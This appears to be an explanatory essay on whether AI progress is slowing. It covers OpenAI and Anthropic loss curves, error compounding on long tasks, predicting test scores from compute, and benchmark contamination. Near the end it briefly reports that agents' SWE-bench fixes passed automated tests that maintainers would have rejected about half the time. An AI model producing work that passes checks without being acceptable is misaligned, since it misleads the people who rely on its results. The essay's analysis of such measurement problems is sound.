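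Nobody has shown that any of this affected OpenAI's figures. But two broad indices of AI capabilities, one from Epoch AI and one from METR, show no break in early 2026. That could mean that the change in loss was partly an artefact, or that loss and ability are only weakly related.

### Anthropic's curve

On 4 December, Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve in response to Pachocki's. These are the values 机器之心 lists, with Fable 5.2 placed at its November release:

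| Model | Date | Loss on Anthropic's code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Early 2024 | 0.295 |
| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | June 2024 to February 2025 | 0.279 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 0.237 |
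| Unreleased model | August 2026 | 0.238 |
| Unreleased model | September 2026 | 0.231 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 |

Anthropic's losses are much lower than OpenAI's, but its models aren't necessarily better. Each company measured loss on its own code, and one codebase may be far more repetitive than the other. Differences in units could matter just as much. For example, a loss of 0.9 per token equals 0.26 per byte if the average token is 3.5 bytes long.

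Kaplan says that only the slopes can be compared, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). Even slopes need to be compared with care, because they also depend on the unit and the text. A fall of 0.01 may be small on one codebase and large on another. It is safer to compare each company's recent progress with its own past progress.

METR found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. It suggests the difference is partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling. Anthropic's loss fell by about 0.020 a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, and by about 0.022 a year from Mythos Preview to Fable 5.2. It fell by 0.052 a year across the three unreleased models, but they cover only three months.

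The released Claude models show steady progress, and the evidence that Anthropic has sped up comes mostly from its unreleased models. This fits gw's account quite well. If research everywhere had suddenly become seven times as productive, we would expect a sharper break in Anthropic's curve too. A smaller acceleration at both companies is still possible.

Release dates also make the timing less certain. In August, Anthropic already had a model with a loss of 0.238, almost the same as Fable 5.2's in November. A chart that uses release dates can therefore be months behind the research, and the delay may vary from model to model. Some of the drop from 0.279 to 0.250 probably comes from a difference in model size, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet was a mid-sized model and Fable belongs to Anthropic's largest class.

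### What a falling curve can and can't establish

Held-out loss was still falling at both companies in November 2026, and the unreleased models had the lowest losses.

This evidence covers only the best models each company produced. A training run that overfitted badly would probably never become a product, so it wouldn't appear on the chart. Neither curve includes training loss, so we also can't tell whether the newest models have a larger generalisation gap than earlier ones.

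Falling loss on code is also only weak evidence about the supply of human text. Developers can generate almost unlimited code and test whether it runs, so we would expect code to be one of the last areas to run short of data. Progress on novels or conversation might be slower, although Ivanov's correlations suggest that it would still be partly related to progress on code.

The curves are even weaker evidence about scaling laws, because the horizontal axis shows time instead of parameters, data or compute. Over three years, OpenAI and Anthropic changed all of these. They also improved their training methods and data, which contributed more than model design in Patel and Han's small experiments. If every year one company used ten times more compute with the same methods, while another kept compute constant and made its methods ten times more efficient, their loss curves could look identical.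 Only the first company would have learned anything about the returns to compute.

Anthropic seems to be closer to the second company. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 operations in training, and often far less. Meta's Llama 3.1 used about 4 × 10^25 in 2024, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, so 10^26 is only about 2.6 times as much. Under the Chinchilla law, that much extra compute would remove about 14% of the loss above the floor. Kaplan credits better algorithms with most of the recent growth in capabilities, and thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 operations in a single run.

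Better methods could therefore keep loss falling even if returns to compute were diminishing steeply. Loss can also stop falling because a company has chosen smaller models, as happened in OpenAI's flat years, even though a larger model would still have been better.

Future curves may be harder to interpret because companies have begun to slow down deliberately. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. Pachocki wants companies to agree on loss limits they won't cross until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. If companies agree, loss could level off at the limit, and on a chart that would look like the ceiling people argued about in 2024.

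To measure the returns to scale, outsiders would need the compute, parameter count and number of training tokens for each point. Raschka has asked for the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. That would help, but the chart would still combine gains from better methods with gains from more compute. A cleaner test would compare models of different sizes trained with the same methods on the same data. Companies already train such models to plan their largest runs, so they could publish the results without training anything new.

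To check for overfitting, companies would have to report training loss alongside held-out loss and say how many times each model went through its training text. Testing on several held-out sets, including some without code, would show whether the improvement is general. Reporting loss per byte would remove the uncertainty about tokenizers. Google has published no comparable curve, so the finding that loss is still falling comes from only two companies.

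## Whether flattening loss would mean flattening ability

Pretraining loss is an average over every token in a text, and most tokens have little effect on whether a model can do a job. Suppose a program has 1,000 tokens and works only if the model gets one particular token right. If the probability of that token rises from 0.5 to 0.99, the program goes from failing half the time to almost never failing, but the model's average loss falls by only 0.0007. Models could therefore become much more useful while their loss hardly changes. Conversely, test scores can rise without much improvement in ability.

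### Why small gains matter on long tasks

A long task has many steps, and a single mistake can ruin it. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, its mistakes are independent, and it can't repair them. It then completes H steps with probability p^H, so it succeeds half the time on tasks of this length:

H = ln 0.5 / ln p

Raising p from 99% to 99.9% looks minor on a test of single steps, but it lengthens the task from about 69 steps to about 693. In the table below, each gain in accuracy is half the size of the last but doubles the length of the task.

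| Accuracy per step | 98% | 99% | 99.5% | 99.75% | 99.875% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steps completed half the time | 34 | 69 | 138 | 277 | 554 |

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this argument to show that task length can grow exponentially even as the gains on each step shrink.

Compounding doesn't remove diminishing returns to compute, though. For accurate models, H is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so if halving the error rate takes 100 times the compute, doubling the task length also takes 100 times the compute. If the error rate could never fall below 0.5%, H would be limited to about 138 steps. The argument works only as long as the error rate keeps falling towards zero.

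### Mistakes that cause more mistakes

Sinha and colleagues also tested whether models behave as the formula assumes. They gave each model a dictionary of common five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. In every turn, the model received one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge, so a failure is a mistake in carrying out the steps.

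The researchers tested seven open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and all but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. A model that stayed 99% accurate on each turn would have lasted about 69 turns before its accuracy over the whole task fell below 50%, but the best model, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15. Larger models still lasted much longer than smaller ones that had done equally well on the first turn, so a test of single steps would have missed most of the benefit of size.

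Earlier mistakes made later ones more likely. When the researchers replaced a model's earlier answers with ones containing a chosen share of errors, a higher share led to more errors at turn 100. This makes sense for a system trained to continue text, since a record full of mistakes is likely to continue with another. Accuracy also fell somewhat when the history contained no errors, apparently because the text had become long. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect on long histories without errors, but earlier mistakes still made them less accurate.

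Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, didn't have this weakness. At turn 100, Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on were about as accurate when every earlier answer was wrong as when every earlier answer was correct. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have taught these models to aim for success instead of continuing the pattern of earlier answers.

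Reasoning also let models do far more in one turn. Without it, even DeepSeek-V3, with 670 billion parameters, couldn't reliably add more than six numbers at once. Of the 2025 reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 Pro could add 120 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, and GPT-5 could add 2,176. If errors were independent, accuracy per step would be 99.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 99.99% for GPT-5, a difference that would barely show on most tests.

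Real work differs from this task partly because workers can often fix their mistakes. If a model makes an error in 1% of steps but catches and repairs nine out of ten, its effective error rate is 0.1%, and the formula gives 693 steps instead of 69. Todd describes a common expectation that error correction will eventually make time horizons grow faster than exponentially, because a model that can plan and correct errors well enough for a task of several weeks should also manage one of several months. That seems plausible for software, where a developer can undo most changes, but less so for work in which mistakes go unnoticed or can't be undone.

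Time horizons were still growing quickly in late 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that they were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models had reached up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. If failures occurred at a constant rate, a model with a 27-hour horizon would have about a 2.5% chance of failing in any given hour. Doubling its horizon would mean cutting that chance to about 1.3%.

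### Predicting test scores from compute

Researchers can also skip loss and predict test scores directly from training compute. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, did this with 130 training runs, using models with up to 17 billion parameters and up to 350 billion tokens. For a fixed number of tokens per parameter, they fitted:

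−ln Q = A/C^α

Q is accuracy on a test, C is training compute, and A and α are constants fitted to each test. On multiple-choice tests, they first rescaled accuracy so that random guessing counts as zero. In an invented example, −ln Q starts at 4.61 and halves with every tenfold increase in compute:

| Compute | 1× | 10× | 100× | 1,000× | 10,000× | 100,000× |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
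| −ln Q | 4.61 | 2.30 | 1.15 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Accuracy | 1% | 10% | 32% | 56% | 75% | 87% |

The values in the middle row shrink by the same factor each time, while accuracy rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. Someone who looked only at accuracy might see a sudden breakthrough followed by a plateau, even though the underlying trend had not changed.

To check the law, Krajewski and colleagues fitted it to smaller runs and predicted the accuracy of runs with up to 6.7 times more compute. Across 12 tests, the average error was 2 percentage points, and the largest was 5.6 points, on school mathematics problems. They also tried the more common method, which predicts loss from compute and then accuracy from loss. Its errors were about three times as large, because errors in the first prediction carried over into the second.

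Loss was still a good guide to accuracy among these models, which all had the same training method. The relationship can break down when developers change the method, particularly when they add reinforcement learning, which this study didn't cover. The study's largest run also took only about a thousandth of the compute used to train Llama 3.1.

The formula can't show whether scores will hit a ceiling below 100%, because Krajewski and colleagues assumed that a model with unlimited compute would answer everything correctly. They suggest setting a lower ceiling for tests with faulty questions. If the answer key is wrong on 5% of questions, a perfect model will score around 95%, and a plateau there is caused by errors in the test rather than a limit on the model's ability.

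### Ceilings that stay and ceilings that move

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated the best scores developers can reach with a given amount of pretraining compute. They collected results for about 5,000 existing models and evaluated over 2,000 more. For each of six tests, they drew an S-shaped curve that only 2% of models with the same pretraining compute should exceed after post-training. They then checked whether a curve fitted to older models still held for newer ones.

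On four of the tests, which covered general knowledge, science and several kinds of reasoning, the old curve still held for newer models. The share of them above the curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 2%. In mathematics, newer models went well beyond the curve.

To separate the effects of size and time, Zhang and colleagues estimated the scores a 13-billion-parameter model could reach in 2022 and in 2026, the start and end of their data. On hard mathematics problems, the estimate rose from 3% to 94%. On MMLU-Pro, a test that depends heavily on knowledge, it rose from 15% to only 52%, and larger models kept a clear advantage. This agrees with Li's finding that newer models know about as many obscure facts as older ones of the same size.

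Ceilings estimated from past models can therefore go out of date quickly. When Zhang and colleagues fitted one curve to older and newer models together, they estimated a best mathematics score of 54% at 10^24 operations. Training a 13-billion-parameter model on about 13 trillion tokens takes that much compute, yet their estimate for the latest models of this size is 94%. The comparison is rough, because some small models now train on much more text, but a gap of 40 percentage points is very large.

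The curves on the other tests could rise too. They describe the methods developers have used so far, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a new type of training or model design could raise them. The mathematics curve may have risen first because programs can check the answers, which makes reinforcement learning easier.

### Better scores at the same loss

OpenAI's models are a clear case of ability rising without lower loss. GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss on OpenAI's code. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports capability scores of 127 for GPT-4o and 149 for o3, with much of the gain coming from reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz concludes that, apart from GPT-4.5's larger size, almost all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. According to Techkoll, Kaplan also observes that large-scale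 reinforcement learning greatly increased capability with almost no change in loss.

Ivanov estimated how much progress doesn't depend on loss. For the 19 open models he had tested, he modelled scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, as a function of each model's release date and its base model's loss. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall. So about half of the progress might have continued even if loss had stayed the same.

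That estimate comes from only 18 months of releases, and Ivanov isn't sure it applies to the leading closed models. The gains might shrink if loss stayed flat for long, since Shen found in chess experiments that better pretrained models improve faster during reinforcement learning.

Capability scores began improving faster well before OpenAI's loss did. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributes it to reasoning models. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), finds that OpenAI's progress on the index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, and Anthropic's only in late 2025. He suggests that both companies got the same one-off boost from reinforcement learning at different times. If so, the boost sped up OpenAI's progress for more than a year without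 showing up in its loss.

In 2026 the mismatch went the other way, as OpenAI's loss showed a break but Epoch AI's and METR's indices did not. METR researchers proposed an explanation in a note on 5 December, which Techkoll summarises. Some models use additional output tokens better than others, for example to reason for longer, and improving this ability can raise test scores even when loss hardly changes. OpenAI's models have relied on lower loss and better use of output tokens to different degrees over time, and both indices let models use output tokens flexibly.

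Suppose better prediction adds 3 points to an index in one year and better use of output tokens adds 12. Suppose that in the next year, better prediction adds 9 points and better use of output tokens adds 6. The index rises by 15 points in both years, even though loss falls much faster in the second.

This explanation fits GPT-4o and o3, but it requires one source of progress to weaken at about the time the other strengthens. That could happen if a company moved researchers and computing power from reinforcement learning back to pretraining. METR presents the idea only as a possibility, in a format that it reviews less thoroughly than its reports. Researchers could test it by limiting old and new models to the same small number of output tokens. If the explanation is right, scores under that limit should show a clearer acceleration in 2026.

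The indices may also be too crude to show a change in the speed of progress. Their units depend on statistical assumptions, so 10 points at the top of the scale may not mean the same improvement as 10 points lower down. The results also depend on which tests an index includes. Todd thinks Anthropic's index probably contains more coding and agent tasks than Epoch AI's, which depends more on mathematics at the high end. An improvement in coding could therefore change the slope of Anthropic's index but barely affect Epoch AI's.

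### Overfitting to the test

Scores can also rise because models have overfitted to the tests. One cause is benchmark contamination, where a model trains on a test's questions or answers. If a model can solve 60% of a test's problems but has memorised the answers to a random fifth of them, it will score 68%. Contamination can therefore hide a slowdown in ability, whereas overfitting in pretraining usually shows up as worse held-out loss.

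A developer can look for contamination by searching the training text for long passages that also appear in the test. This misses translated or reworded questions, and outsiders usually can't search the training text. They can instead compare a model's scores on old questions with its scores on new ones of similar difficulty. A large drop on the new questions suggests the model memorised some of the old ones.

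Zhang and colleagues used a related method on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for American school students. Models released before the competition couldn't have trained on its questions, but later models could have. The researchers used each model's score on MATH-500, an older test, to predict its AIME score:

logit(AIME score) = α + β·logit(MATH-500 score) + γ·(1 for models released after the competition, otherwise 0)

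The logit of a score s is ln(s/(1 − s)). If γ were 0.5, a later model that should have scored 50% would score 62%. The estimate of γ across 90 models was positive, but if there were no real difference, an estimate at least this far from zero would still occur about 15% of the time. The test therefore found no clear evidence of contamination, though it can't rule out a modest amount.

The method can miss contamination. All the models are newer than MATH-500, so they could have trained on leaked answers to that test, which would raise the expected AIME score and hide some of the inflation. The method can also give a false alarm if later models are better at competition problems for legitimate reasons.

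Results from fresh material give some evidence that the gains are real. Sinha and colleagues generated their addition problems with a program, so models couldn't have memorised the answers, yet the differences between models were still enormous. Ivanov's loss figures also came from fresh text, and together with release date they explained 90% of the variation in capability scores. We wouldn't expect such a close relationship if the scores came mostly from memorised answers. But some of the gain of 6.9 points a year at fixed loss could come from contamination, or from developers training models on tasks that closely resemble the tests.

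A score can overstate ability even if no answers have leaked. In SWE-bench Verified, models fix problems in real software projects, and automated tests check the fixes. METR's *Notes* page summarises a March 2026 study in which project maintainers would have rejected about half of the fixes that passed. The agents might have done better with human feedback, as a new programmer would. If the proportion rejected stays the same, the gap doesn't create a false trend, because halving every score leaves the rate of growth unchanged. The gap would hide a slowdown only if models were improving faster at passing the tests than at writing software that maintainers would accept.
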